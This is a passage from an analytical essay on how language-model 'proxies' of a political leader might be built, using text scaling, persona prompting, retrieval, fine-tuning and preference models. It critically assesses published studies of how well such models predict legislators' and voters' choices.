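Here α_i allows for the length of the document, since a long speech contains more of every word, and ψ_j allows for how common the word is in general. θ_i is the document's position on the line, which the researcher wants to know, and β_j measures how strongly the word's use depends on that position.

Suppose α is 0 for two speeches, and the word "subsidy" has a ψ of 1 and a β of 0.5. A speech at position +1 should contain it about 4.5 times (e to the power 1.5), and a speech at −1 about 1.6 times. A word like "the" has a β near zero, so its expected count barely changes with position.

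The software estimates all of these values from the word counts, using a procedure described in *Wordkrill* (Riesch, 2025). It starts with rough guesses, then holds the word values fixed and finds the document positions that best fit the counts. It rescales those positions to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, then holds them fixed and solves for the word values. It repeats these steps until the numbers stop changing, and the output is a position for each document.

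Wordfish ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "I will cut taxes, I will not cut subsidies" from "I will cut subsidies, I will not cut taxes". It also finds the largest difference between the documents, which a researcher has to interpret afterwards and which may be one of topic or style. In a president's corpus, the largest difference would probably be between rally speeches and legal documents, so θ would measure formality.

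Researchers have partly fixed this. Lauderdale and Herzog (2014) scale the speeches in each legislative debate separately and then combine the results, so that a speech on fishing is not compared directly with one on defence. Riesch adds a βθ term for each additional line, so that a document can have positions on several lines, though his model still has Wordfish's other weaknesses. A builder could scale a president's orders and speeches separately. The result would still be a position on a line, and an official would have to work out from it what the president would think of her memo.

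### Estimating a president's position from choices

Legislators vote thousands of times, and political scientists use those votes to estimate each legislator's ideal point, her preferred position for policy on a left–right scale. The closer a bill is to her ideal point, the more likely she is to vote for it. Presidents don't vote in Congress, so political scientists usually count a president's public position on a bill as a vote and treat him as a legislator who misses most votes.

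Presidents take no recorded position on many votes. Clinton, Jackman and Jackman (2013), in *Characterizing Chief Executives*, count only 29 positions by Barack Obama on the 1,649 recorded votes of the 2009–10 Congress. Voteview's *Presidential Support Scores* warns that counts depend on how each source infers the president's position. Voteview's *The Presidential Square Wave Through the 113th Congress* used 803 positions Obama had taken by the end of 2015, and a model of this kind classified over 95 percent of them correctly.

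The positions are also a biased sample, because presidents choose when to take one, perhaps to rescue a struggling bill or claim credit for a popular one. Across five Congresses, Clinton and colleagues found that 24 percent of the votes on which the president took a position were bipartisan, compared with 46 percent of the others. *Where Does the President Stand?* (Treier, 2009) found that the estimates depended heavily on which positions were included, and that presidents often looked more moderate once the bills they had signed were counted. Other researchers add nominations, treaties and vetoes. Edwards had developed such a method for earlier presidents, but in *Presidential Ideal Points in the Age of Trump* (July 2025) he wrote that he had not yet seen a good estimate for Trump.

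Clinton and colleagues proposed an alternative that ignores the president's own statements and acts. They estimated how legislators' ideal points depend on their party and on how their districts voted for president, then applied the same relationship to the president's party and the national vote. The resulting estimates classified presidents' known positions nearly as well as estimates fitted to those positions. So a proxy could do well on bills that divide the parties using only the president's party and the national vote. Its builder should check that it predicts better than this method before concluding that it captures anything more about him.

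### Asking a language model to play the part

These older methods all produce scores, whereas persona prompting produces a written answer to any question the user types. It needs only an instruction to answer as the leader.

Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a very short instruction in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*. They told Llama 3, an open model from Meta, that it was a particular member of Congress, gave it the first 20 characters of one of that member's real tweets, and asked it to finish the tweet. For comparison, they gave the same task to a model they had told only to be a helpful assistant.

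The model sometimes refused on the grounds that it could not write something that defamed or harassed others. Helm and colleagues discarded those cases. Most members had none, but for one member they had to remove 95 of 100 tweets. This could badly distort a proxy for a leader who often insults people, because the remaining answers would be the polite ones.

Li, Gong and Jiang (2025), in *Political Actor Agent*, used longer prompts that gave a language model a profile of each member of the House of Representatives, with personal details, facts about the district, bills the member had sponsored and 20 past votes. The model considered each new bill as a legislator using her own judgement, as one following her constituents and as one following party leaders, then combined the three views into a predicted vote. It first predicted the votes of party leaders and others closely connected to the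 bill, and the remaining members' prompts included the result.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the model's input one at a time to see which mattered. Accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points without the profile, by 8 when only the past votes were removed, and by 1 without the facts about the district. Swapping the names of legislators who disagreed with each other lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, so the model seems to have relied more on the record it was given than on what it had learned about famous names.

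When the profile included every available past vote instead of a sample of 20, accuracy fell as the record grew, possibly because the votes crowded out everything else. A builder who pastes all of a president's writings into a prompt may therefore get a worse proxy than one who chooses 20 good examples. Answers can also vary between runs. When Li and colleagues ran the same 50 predictions 20 times each, the more accurate of the two models they tested was also the less consistent. They recommend running each prediction several times.

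The method also generates reasons for its predictions. It correctly predicted that one Republican legislator would support a commemorative coin for the Marine Corps, and the reasons it generated were that he respected the military, many of his voters had served, and his party's leaders backed the bill. These reasons are plausible, but nobody checked them against the legislator's own. An official who reads a similar explanation of the president's predicted view should treat it as part of the prediction, not as evidence for it.

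### Retrieval, and a memo about broadband

Retrieval software finds relevant passages in the corpus by converting each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Helm and colleagues used lists of 768 numbers. The software converts the question in the same way, then picks the passages whose lists point in the most similar direction, as measured by cosine similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

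Their system added one old tweet to each prompt, which made the tweets it generated harder to tell from real ones. But by their description, the software searched for the old tweet most similar to the one the model was supposed to complete, and an official with a new question has no such tweet to search with. They also suggest making the search favour recent passages, but they did not try this.

In an invented example, officials who run a rural broadband programme send the president a memo proposing to let satellite companies compete for grants that have so far gone only to fibre. The proxy's software searches the corpus and finds a promise of fibre to every farm, which the president repeated at six rallies. It merges the six copies into one. It also finds an executive order and a recent post. A language model then reads each passage and judges whether it supports the memo.

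A builder might rate each document by multiplying its similarity score by two weights, one for its age and one for its type. The age weight halves every 12 months, and the type weight reflects how much the builder trusts that kind of document.

| Passage | Age | Similarity | Type weight | Age weight | Total | Supports the memo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rally promise of fibre to every farm | 24 months | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.06 | No |
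| Order to fund the cheapest technology that is fast enough | 12 months | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Post attacking the owner of a satellite company | This week | 0.70 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.14 | No |

The supporting passage contributes 0.30 of a total of 0.50, so the memo scores 60 out of 100. Suppose the builder has set the proxy to recommend approval only above 75 and rejection only below 25. A score of 60 falls between these thresholds, so the proxy makes no recommendation. It shows the official the score and the three passages, with dates and links to the originals, and refers the memo to a human. The official can use the links to check the passages, since a language model can misstate a passage it cites.

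The score is sensitive to how the post is interpreted and weighted. The post might be about a personal quarrel rather than grants. If the language model had classified it that way and ignored it, the score would have been 0.30 out of 0.36, or 83, and the proxy would have recommended approval. If the builder had raised the type weight for posts to 0.5, the score would have been 42. Neither change involves new information about what the president wants. A score of 60 also doesn't mean that the president has a 60 percent chance of approving. To claim that, the builder would have to show that the president approved about 60 percent of past memos with similar scores.

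The search can also miss relevant passages, such as a veto message that refers to the programme only by an acronym. Because it ranks passages by similarity, it will always return something, even if the president has never mentioned broadband and the closest match is a remark about a bad phone line. The builder therefore needs to set a minimum similarity, below which the proxy reports that it has found nothing relevant.

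### Fine-tuning on the leader's words

The simplest kind of fine-tuning continues the model's original training, now on the leader's speeches and posts. At each word, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more likely. Training minimises the sum of −log P(w_t | w_1, ..., w_(t−1)) over the text, where w_t is the t-th word.

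Training rewards the model for sounding like the leader. Suppose a president's 3,000-word speech contains the sentence "I will veto this bill". The word "veto" reveals what he intends, but it is only one of the 3,000 words the model is trained to predict. The model can reduce its error much more by learning his greetings, his favourite adjectives and his habit of thanking the governor. Learning his positions helps somewhat, because a model that knows he opposes a bill will be better at predicting what he says about it. But training gives no extra weight to getting the position right, and if a speechwriter wrote the text, the model is learning to sound like the speechwriter.

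A fine-tuned model can be very convincing and often wrong. Its builder may not notice, because readers naturally judge whether its output sounds right. A fine-tuned model is also harder to correct than a retrieval system. If the president reverses a position, the builder of a retrieval system can add the new statement the same day, while a fine-tuned model has to be trained again. Its weights don't record which speech each position came from, so the old position may persist after retraining, and the model can't reliably cite its sources unless the builder adds retrieval.

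Builders can train the model more directly on the president's decisions by pairing past memos with the decisions made on them and calculating the training error only on the decision. The word "approved" or "rejected" would then account for nearly all of the error instead of a three-thousandth of it. Each word's error is still calculated the same way, but the builder needs a large collection of memos that the president decided on.

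### Learning from choices between options

A preference model does away with imitation and learns only from choices. Its input is pairs of options, together with a record of which one the leader picked. The model reads each option and gives it a score u, and the probability that the leader prefers option a to option b is

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and AI companies have long used it to train chatbots on people's choices between two answers. It is also the previous section's rule for imperfect choosers, applied to two options, with the leader's reliability β absorbed into the scores. The probability of choosing a is 50 percent if the scores are equal, about 73 percent if a is ahead by 1, and about 88 percent if a is ahead by 2.

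Training adjusts the scores to make the leader's recorded choices more probable, regardless of how well he expressed himself. Suppose the model gives satellite grants a score 2 points above fibre-only grants. If the president chose satellite, the error is −log 0.88, or about 0.13, and the scores barely change. If he chose fibre, the error is −log 0.12, or about 2.1, and the scores change a lot.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change its output. A score of 3 by itself therefore doesn't mean that a memo is acceptable. The model can compare the broadband memo with an alternative, such as leaving the grants as they are, but someone has to supply the alternative, and their choice can influence the answer. The formula also assumes that all the options fit into a single ranking. If the president prefers satellite to fibre, fibre to a tax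 credit, and a tax credit to satellite, no set of scores can represent those preferences.

The main obstacle is the shortage of recorded choices in which the rejected option is also known. Public records mostly show what a leader chose and omit what he turned down. A veto reveals both options, but they seldom differ on only one issue. Internal memos that list options for the president to tick would be much better, and a government building its own proxy might have some, but there would not be many on any one subject. A broadband proposal that varied in just ten yes-or-no features could take 1,024 forms, and the president may never have considered any of them.

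AI companies solve this problem by paying large numbers of people to make comparisons. A president could make some himself. Ten a week would come to 520 a year, which might be enough to model his preferences on a few subjects he cares about. But because he would be making hypothetical choices quickly and with nothing at stake, they would be closer to stated preferences than to revealed ones.

A builder can also train the model on many people's choices first and then adjust it with the few available from one person, which is a common way to personalise a preference model. For a president, the other people might be his cabinet, his senior aides or his party's members of Congress. Their choices would fill many of the gaps, and the method might work well wherever the president agrees with them. But he has made no choices about rural broadband, so the builder would have nothing to adjust the model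 with, and it would predict whatever his agriculture secretary and her colleagues tend to prefer.

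## How well such models predict real decisions

Whichever method they use, builders have to compare the proxy's predictions with decisions the president went on to make, because a proxy can sound like him and still predict his decisions poorly.

### What a fair test needs

A proxy can easily get a misleadingly good score if it is tested on decisions that its corpus already describes. If a president vetoes a farm bill in June and talks about the veto in July, a proxy that can search the July speeches can look up the decision instead of predicting it. To prevent this, the builder can use a temporal split, giving the proxy only texts from before a chosen date and testing it only on later decisions.

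The answer can also leak in through the language model's original training. If a company trained the model on news articles up to December, its weights may already reflect the June veto, however carefully the builder dated the corpus. So the test has to use decisions made after the model's training data ends. Companies usually state that cutoff date, but outsiders can't check it.

A score also means little without a simple baseline to compare it with. Suppose a senator votes with her party on 90 of 100 bills. A rule that always predicts the party line will be right 90 percent of the time, so a model that scores 91 percent adds very little.

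Two different models could also score that 91 percent. One might predict all 90 ordinary votes correctly but only one of the ten surprising ones, while the other predicts 83 of the ordinary votes and eight of the surprising ones. Someone who wants to know when the senator will break with her party needs the second model, so a fair test scores surprising decisions separately.

The last requirement is calibration. Of the memos that a proxy gives an 80 percent chance of approval, the president should approve about 80 percent. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of approval and y is 1 if the president approved the memo and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Plain accuracy counts each wrong prediction as one mistake, but the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes more. If the president rejects a memo, a predicted 95 percent chance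 of approval adds 0.90 to the total before averaging, while a predicted 60 percent chance adds 0.36.

### The digital twin of Congress

Helm and colleagues used their digital twin of Congress to imitate tweets and to predict votes on 13 bills. For each bill, ChatGPT wrote 20 questions based on the official summary, such as whether the member supported the bill's relief measures. For each question, software found the member's most similar tweet from before the vote. Llama-3-8B then used the member's name and that tweet to generate 20 separate tweets answering the question.

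The software converted the generated tweets into lists of numbers, averaged the 20 attempts, and measured how far apart the members' answers were. This produced a map for each bill, with members who gave similar answers close together. To predict a member's vote, a classifier took the majority vote of her nearest neighbours on the map.

The median accuracy across the 13 bills was 0.87, compared with 0.62 when Helm and colleagues built the maps from the old tweets instead of the generated ones. They conclude that Llama can turn old tweets containing little information about a vote into new ones containing much more. But the prompt also included the member's name, so some of the extra information may come from what the model learned about her party in training. Helm and colleagues did not repeat the vote test without the names.

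The twin predicted votes on some bills less well than a rule that each member votes with most of her party. One was the American Rescue Plan, the Democrats' 2021 Covid relief bill. Helm and colleagues suggest that Republicans knew it would pass and voted against it out of party loyalty, whatever they thought of the policy. The twin did better than the party rule on bills where that rule worked poorly.

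For two reasons, 0.87 is a poor guide to how well a presidential proxy would do. First, the classifier learned from other members' votes on the same bill. Helm and colleagues divided the members into ten groups and predicted each group's votes from those of the other nine, so the classifier already had about 90 percent of the votes. Without them, the map would show which members resembled each other but not which part of it corresponded to yes votes. A proxy predicting whether a president would veto a bill would have no comparable votes to learn from, because only the president makes that decision.

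The second problem is that Helm and colleagues tried classifiers that used 1, 5, 9, 19 or 49 neighbours and reported whichever did best on each bill. They acknowledge in a footnote that this usually overstates accuracy. Both versions of the map had this advantage, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.62 is more reliable than either number. The party rule had no settings to choose from, so the comparison with it favours the twin.

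The model's training data may also have included some of the results. Meta released the model in April 2024, and most of the 13 votes took place then or later, but the vote on the American Rescue Plan was held three years earlier.

Helm and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely each senator was to break with her party on a bill after the House had voted on it. Her "flip score" is 1 divided by her distance on the map from the nearest House member of her party who broke with the party on that bill. A senator at a distance of 0.5 scores 2, and one at a distance of 0.1 scores 10. On the four bills that also had a recorded vote in the Senate, senators with higher scores broke with their party more often.

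This is encouraging, but Helm and colleagues grouped the senators into six bands before comparing them. Defections rose from band to band, which doesn't show how often the score would have identified the right senator. The score also requires a set of known rebels to measure from, which a president doesn't have.

### Predicting votes without colleagues' votes

The Political Actor Agent's task is closer to what a presidential proxy would have to do, because Li and colleagues didn't give it any actual votes on the new bill. They tested it on 432 members of the House in the two Congresses that began in 2021 and 2023, using earlier votes for the members' profiles and later votes for the test.

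When Li and colleagues reserved only the earliest 20 percent of votes for training, the version using GPT-4o-mini was right 91.8 percent of the time, while the best of five older methods scored 86.5 percent. The older methods learn from the whole training record, whereas the language model uses a sample of 20 votes. With 60 percent of the votes reserved for training, the gap narrowed to 92.1 percent against 91.7. The language model's main advantage was needing few examples, which would matter a great deal for a president with a short record of choices.

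Li and colleagues' table of results has no party-line baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of the 92 percent accuracy came from party membership. Replacing names and bill numbers with random numbers lowered accuracy by only one percentage point, but a model might still recognise a well-known bill from its contents. The profiles also drew on March 2024 versions of Wikipedia pages, which could mention things their subjects did after some of the test votes.

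Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, gave a model even less information. They tested it on 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 major proposals in 2024. The prompt included the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group, but no past votes. It described each proposal using speeches about it by the groups' representatives, in random order and without names. The model wrote out some reasoning and then chose for, against or abstain.

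About 77 percent of the real votes were in favour, so a model that always answered "for" would be right 77 percent of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Kreutner and colleagues reported an F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R). For votes against, P is the share of predicted "against" votes that really were against, and R is the share of real "against" votes that the model found. They averaged the F1 scores for the three outcomes, weighting each score by how common that outcome was. The best model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, got a weighted F1 of 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always answering "for".

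Much of that improvement seems to come from party membership. Kreutner and colleagues tried different prompts on a smaller Llama model, which scored 0.681 with only the member's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 when all the other personal details were added.

The models also predicted less common choices poorly. The best one almost never predicted an abstention, although 6 percent of the real votes were abstentions. Members often abstain for tactical reasons, such as when their national party and their European group disagree, and the prompt contained no information about such conflicts. Li and colleagues also included abstentions, yet report an F1 score above 0.91 with all three outcomes weighted equally, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

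Within each national party, the smaller Llama model's predictions varied nearly as much as the real votes did. However, a model can predict a realistic amount of dissent without correctly identifying who will dissent. Similarly, a leader's proxy could predict the correct number of vetoes but for the wrong bills.

Kreutner and colleagues took more care than most researchers to avoid leakage. They chose Llama because Meta says its training data ended before 16 January 2024, the date of the first vote in the test. They note that they could not verify this, and that the training data may include votes on similar earlier proposals.

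### Leaders whose views differ from the model's

Kreutner and colleagues' models predicted votes most accurately for the centre-left and liberal groups and least accurately for the groups at either end of the political spectrum. When the researchers told the larger Llama model only to be a helpful assistant, it voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, much as the social democrats and liberals did. Its predictions for those groups may therefore have been accurate partly because their members voted the way the model does by default.

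In one test, Llama rewrote every speech to argue the opposite side. The predicted votes of members of centrist groups hardly changed, while those of members on the far left and far right moved sharply towards "against". Overall, F1 fell from 0.772 to 0.753 under the prompt used for this comparison. For a leader whose views are far from the model's default, a proxy's prediction may depend on whether the memo makes the proposal sound attractive.

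In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) found a similar pattern in Switzerland, where he built digital twins of six political parties. Each twin combines models of the party's individual lawmakers, based on their votes, speeches and party documents from 2003 to 2023. The lawmaker models discuss a bill through a mediator, another language model, which drafts a joint statement of at most 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and revises it over five rounds.

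Gudiño-Rosero gave each lawmaker's model that lawmaker's actual vote on the bill, so his study does not test whether the models can predict votes. It measures whether the joint statement represented the factions within the party better than the party's own press release did. On 12 bills that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, the statement clearly did so in 47 of the 62 cases where he had a press release to compare. He used the models' own ratings of how well each text represented them, so the result depends on whether the models resemble the real lawmakers.

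Gudiño-Rosero compared the models' ratings of press releases with ratings based on what the same lawmakers later said in parliament about the same bills. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats and 0.54 for the Greens, but only 0.25 for the centrist party Die Mitte and 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. He suggests that conservative views may vary more, or that politicians on the left may state more explicitly what they want done. Bias in the training data is another possibility. Accuracy figures averaged over a whole parliament may therefore overstate how well a proxy for a conservative president would perform.

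### Digital twins of ordinary people

Ordinary people are easier to study than politicians because researchers can interview them at length and then ask them new questions. Park and colleagues (2024) did this with about 1,000 people. According to Kreutner and colleagues, models built from the interviews reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

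A model's relative accuracy is its accuracy divided by how consistently the person repeats their own answers. If someone gives the same answer 80 percent of the time when asked again, a model with a relative accuracy of 85 percent matches about 68 percent of their answers. A tester could use the same correction for a leader. If a president would decide one memo in five differently two weeks later, no proxy can be right much more than 80 percent of the time, and it would be unfair to count the remaining errors against it. But a president's consistency is hard to measure, because he would probably notice if he were given the same memo twice.

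Survey answers are also stated preferences, and few presidents would sit for a long interview to help someone model them. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, are less optimistic about simulating survey respondents at all, citing Cao and colleagues (2025) as evidence that language models do this only to a limited extent.

An experiment in Brazil by Gudiño-Rosero shows that predictions can be mediocre for individuals and still useful for groups. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six language models on half of the volunteers and tested them on the other half, giving the models only facts about each person such as age, education, location and political leaning. The best model predicted 76.7 percent of the choices correctly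 and three others between 69 and 71 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

His baseline was a rule that people on the left choose Lula's policies and people on the right choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat it in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65 to 77 percent of the time when both policies came from the same programme, where the rule makes no prediction, which is evidence that they had learned more than party loyalty. But they may have learned which policies were popular with everyone, and a rule that always picked the more popular policy might have done well too.

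The predictions were much more useful for estimating the preferences of the group as a whole. Gudiño-Rosero ranked the policies by how often volunteers chose them, then tried to reproduce the ranking from the choices of 5 percent of the volunteers. This sample accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in how often the full group chose each policy. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75 percent.

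A group's average can be accurate even when many of the individual predictions are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel. A leader proxy predicts only one person, so its errors can't cancel across people. Some of the models also gave inconsistent answers when Gudiño-Rosero reversed the order of the two policies, in some cases choosing the same policy less than 70 percent of the time.

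### Words and deeds

None of these studies tested what happens when a person says one thing and does another, which is a central problem for a proxy that works mostly from speeches. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Words or Deeds?*, using records of a game in which 42 students at a Chinese university played against AI agents. Each student played six rounds against each of five agents. Before each round, the student could chat with the agent, and then both chose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 2 points. If only one defected, the defector got 3 points and the other got nothing. If both defected, neither got anything. Students therefore had a reason to promise cooperation and then defect.

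Zhang and colleagues asked eight language models to predict whether a student would cooperate or defect in each round from her earlier choices, the conversation, or both. They measured how often a model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen round in which the student cooperated than to one in which she defected. Guessing would get 0.50. The models got 0.80 with only the earlier choices, 0.70 with only the conversations, and 0.79 with both, so adding the conversations did not detectably improve the predictions.

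That average hid a large change in which rounds the models got right. In 646 of the analysed rounds, the student had said what she was about to do.

| Rounds | Number | Accuracy from earlier choices in the game | Accuracy with the current conversation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student kept her word | 470 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Student broke her word | 176 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| All | 646 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

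When the models could see the conversation, they mostly predicted that students would do what they said. This made the predictions more accurate in the 470 rounds where students kept their word, but much less accurate in the 176 where they didn't. A tester who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that seeing the conversation hadn't hurt the predictions.

The models were also badly calibrated. In 53 rounds, a student announced that she would make a choice she had not yet made in that game. The models gave her a 13 percent chance of following through when they saw only her earlier choices, and 69 percent when they also saw the conversation. Students followed through 40 percent of the time, so the announcements were informative, but much less so than the models predicted.

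Zhang and colleagues improved the predictions by giving the models a record of what the student had said and then done in each earlier round. For those same unexpected announcements, the average prediction fell from 69 to 40 percent, which matched the actual rate. The record helped less after a student had broken her word, when the models gave her a 40 percent chance of cooperating and the actual rate was 29 percent.

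Someone building a model of a president could do the same by pairing each past threat or promise with what he later did about it. This would take more work than in the game, where every statement was about a choice due within minutes. A president may say he will end a subsidy but never receive a bill that would let him do so.

The evidence also carries over only partly because the players were students with little at stake, and the models answered without reasoning first. A president's words have bigger consequences, so he may choose them more carefully, but he also has more to gain by bluffing. The warning about averages still applies, because if a president usually does what he says, a proxy that always predicts he will keep his word will score well overall but fail when he bluffs.

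### A forecast of the State of the Union

A proxy can also imitate a leader well without predicting any of his choices. The week before Trump's 2026 State of the Union address, Statt, a company that makes AI tools for policy and government workers, forecast the full transcript. Its software had analysed sources including his social media posts, previous addresses and think-tank documents. Semafor reported that the forecast ran to nearly 5,000 words and included applause breaks and off-the-cuff attacks on Democrats. In it, Trump opened by declaring that America was in its "Golden Age", then turned to the economy, trade, border security and health care.

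Steve Glickman, Statt's chief executive, said the forecast was meant to get the overall points right, not necessarily every detail. Semafor's writer doubted that anyone needed AI to know that Trump would discuss the economy and the border. The article came out before the speech, so it could not compare the forecast with what Trump said.

Scoring the forecast by its topics would be too generous. Presidents tend to return to the same subjects, so the baseline should be a list of the topics in Trump's previous address. Matching his phrases would show that the software could imitate him. To show that it could predict his choices, the forecast would have to correctly name something he had not yet announced, such as a new tariff or a bill he would ask Congress to pass. It should also lose points for predicting announcements he didn't make, since a long enough forecast will contain a few lucky guesses.

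### Decisions by heads of government

None of these studies tested a proxy on the decisions of a head of government. The Voteview model that correctly classified over 95 percent of Obama's positions on bills was fitted to those same positions, so its score does not show how well it would have forecast new ones.

Solopova and colleagues studied decisions closer to those a head of government makes. They used four crisis exercises from American graduate programmes, in which groups of students represented governments, companies and other organisations. The exercises covered Greenland and the Arctic, the Middle East, tensions over Taiwan, and an American wildfire. Each group picked one economic, one security and one political action from short menus. The researchers then gave six current language models the same briefings and menus.

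In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time, depending on the model. In the second, this fell to 16 to 33 percent. The menus had three to six options, so random guessing would match the students about 17 to 33 percent of the time, and by the second round the models did no better. Part of the drop may be due to the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement of the four but lasted only one round, so the second-round figures leave it out.

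The models in this experiment had no information about the particular students they were meant to match. Their low scores show that a general language model cannot predict a decision-maker's choices from the situation alone. A proxy that had a leader's record might do much better, or might have the same trouble once a crisis moved beyond anything in the record.

A government could run its own test of how well a proxy predicts its president's decisions. Staff would freeze the corpus on a set date, have the proxy predict his decision on each memo due to reach him, and lock the predictions away until he had decided. If he saw them beforehand, he might simply accept them and make the proxy look accurate.

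Learning how accurately the proxy predicts surprising decisions would take a long time. If the proxy got 90 of 100 decisions right, the tester could be fairly confident that its true accuracy was between about 82 and 95 percent. But if only ten of those decisions were surprising and the proxy got five of them right, its true accuracy on surprising decisions could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent. Narrowing that range to plus or minus ten points would take nearly 100 surprising decisions, and the president's preferences might change before he had made that many.

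## Questions the leader has never considered

The vote and survey studies can't test Rozenshtein's claim that a model could give the president an "opinion" on everything, because they compared predictions with choices people had actually made. If the president never takes up a question, there is no choice to compare the prediction with, and the builder has to decide what would count as a correct answer.

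### Three targets and a wetlands permit

A proxy could predict what the president would say if an aide stopped him in a corridor and asked, or what he would decide after an hour's briefing with advisers arguing in front of him. It could also look for the option that would best serve his aims, whether or not he would choose it. Rozenshtein's lecture doesn't specify which of these the model would do.

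A leader's offhand answer, his answer after a briefing, and the answer that serves his aims are often the same. A president who has vetoed two tax increases would probably reject a third whether he was asked in the corridor or after a briefing, and rejecting it probably serves his aims. The three answers differ when his priorities conflict, as they could over the wetlands permits in Rozenshtein's lecture.

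Suppose a gas company has bought 40 acres of marsh and wants a permit to fill in the marsh and build a pipeline station. The marsh absorbs floodwater that would otherwise reach farms downstream. The president has never mentioned wetlands, but he has promised more gas, support for farmers, and an end to federal officials telling people what to do with their land.

If an aide asks the president whether the company should be free to build on its own land, he says yes at once. In a briefing he sees a map of 60 farms that would flood every few years, remembers that farmers own land too, and refuses the permit. An analyst with more time finds a site for the station nine miles away that would deliver the same gas eight months later and flood nobody. That site seems to serve the president's aims best, but he might reject it because he wants the station open before the midterm elections. His record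 also doesn't show whether opening it by then is one of his aims or he is just impatient.

The record is consistent with all of these answers. A search that starts from energy policy will find his speeches about gas, which support granting the permit, while one that starts from farm policy will find statements that support refusing it. His promise about land supports both the company and the farmers. Even if all his promises were clear and sincere, he has never had to say which matters more when they conflict, so 100 more speeches repeating them wouldn't help.

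### Preferences that form when someone asks

The president may also have no preference about the marsh until someone asks him. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes a view that emerged from two decades of research on decisions, that people often construct their preferences while answering a question instead of reporting ones they already had. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which two ways of asking should produce the same ranking but don't.

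In a well-known example, people choose between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and a bet with a small chance of a large one. Many choose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic discuss many such reversals in a later book, also called *The Construction of Preference*. These reversals make it hard to say what a person prefers apart from how the preference is measured.

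People do have some stable preferences. They will choose $1,000 over $10 however the choice is worded, and a president who has spent 30 years attacking a treaty won't start supporting it because of how a memo describes it. Constructed preferences are most likely when a question is unfamiliar and its considerations conflict, as in the marsh case. A proxy is supposed to supply missing opinions on these same questions.

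A proxy can predict a preference before the president has formed it. If he reliably sides with whoever will lose a home, the builder can forecast his decision about the farms even though he has never heard of them. But the forecast depends on the briefing. Suppose advisers could write ten equally accurate briefings on the marsh, and the president would approve the permit after six of them and refuse it after four. A perfect proxy would then put the chance of approval at 60 percent, and adding more speeches would not move the figure closer to 0 or 100. The official might mistake this figure for uncertainty about what the president thinks, when it reflects how much his decision depends on who writes the briefing.

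While the president is available, a builder could test whether his answers to unfamiliar questions depend on how the questions are posed. Staff would give him a sample of them in two forms that contain the same facts, some weeks apart, and count how often his answer changed. If it changed on 40 percent of the questions about land use, the proxy should decline to answer questions on that subject. A few answers might change only because he had learned something in between, so staff would also need to repeat some questions word for word.

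The way a government asks its questions therefore affects the answers it gets. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, makes this point about law and gives group deliberation, such as a jury's, as an important case. A meeting at which the agriculture secretary objects to the permit helps the president form a view on it. If a proxy replaces the meeting, it has to predict how that argument would have turned out.

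More computation may not help identify the option that best serves the president's aims either. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) considers hard choices, in which neither option is better and the two aren't exactly equal. He argues that if the values of the options don't determine the rational choice, AI won't change that. AI can help a person who commits to one option develop new reasons for it, but the person has to make the commitment. If the choice between gas and farms is hard in this sense, there is no hidden ranking for the proxy to find, and the president has to decide which to stand for.

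### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long debated a similar choice about elected representatives. A delegate votes as her constituents would, while a trustee uses her own judgement about what is good for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgement to suit their opinion would be betraying them.

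A proxy that gives the president's immediate answer acts as a delegate, and one that looks for the best option for his aims acts as a trustee. A proxy that predicts what he would decide after a briefing falls between the two, because it has to predict how new facts would change his mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of "extrapolated volition" (2004) goes further by using the values people would hold if they knew more, reasoned better and had longer to deliberate.

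In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models as both delegates and trustees. GPT-4o generated biographies of 100 fictional American voters with varied backgrounds. Four models voted on their behalf on contested policies, such as the minimum wage and immigration, and on five questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well each outcome would serve the voter.

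In one version of the trustee test, the model scored a yes vote and a no vote from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers combined the scores for each vote with the formula

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

and recorded whichever vote had the higher total. Here u₀ is the score for the first five years, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the future counts.

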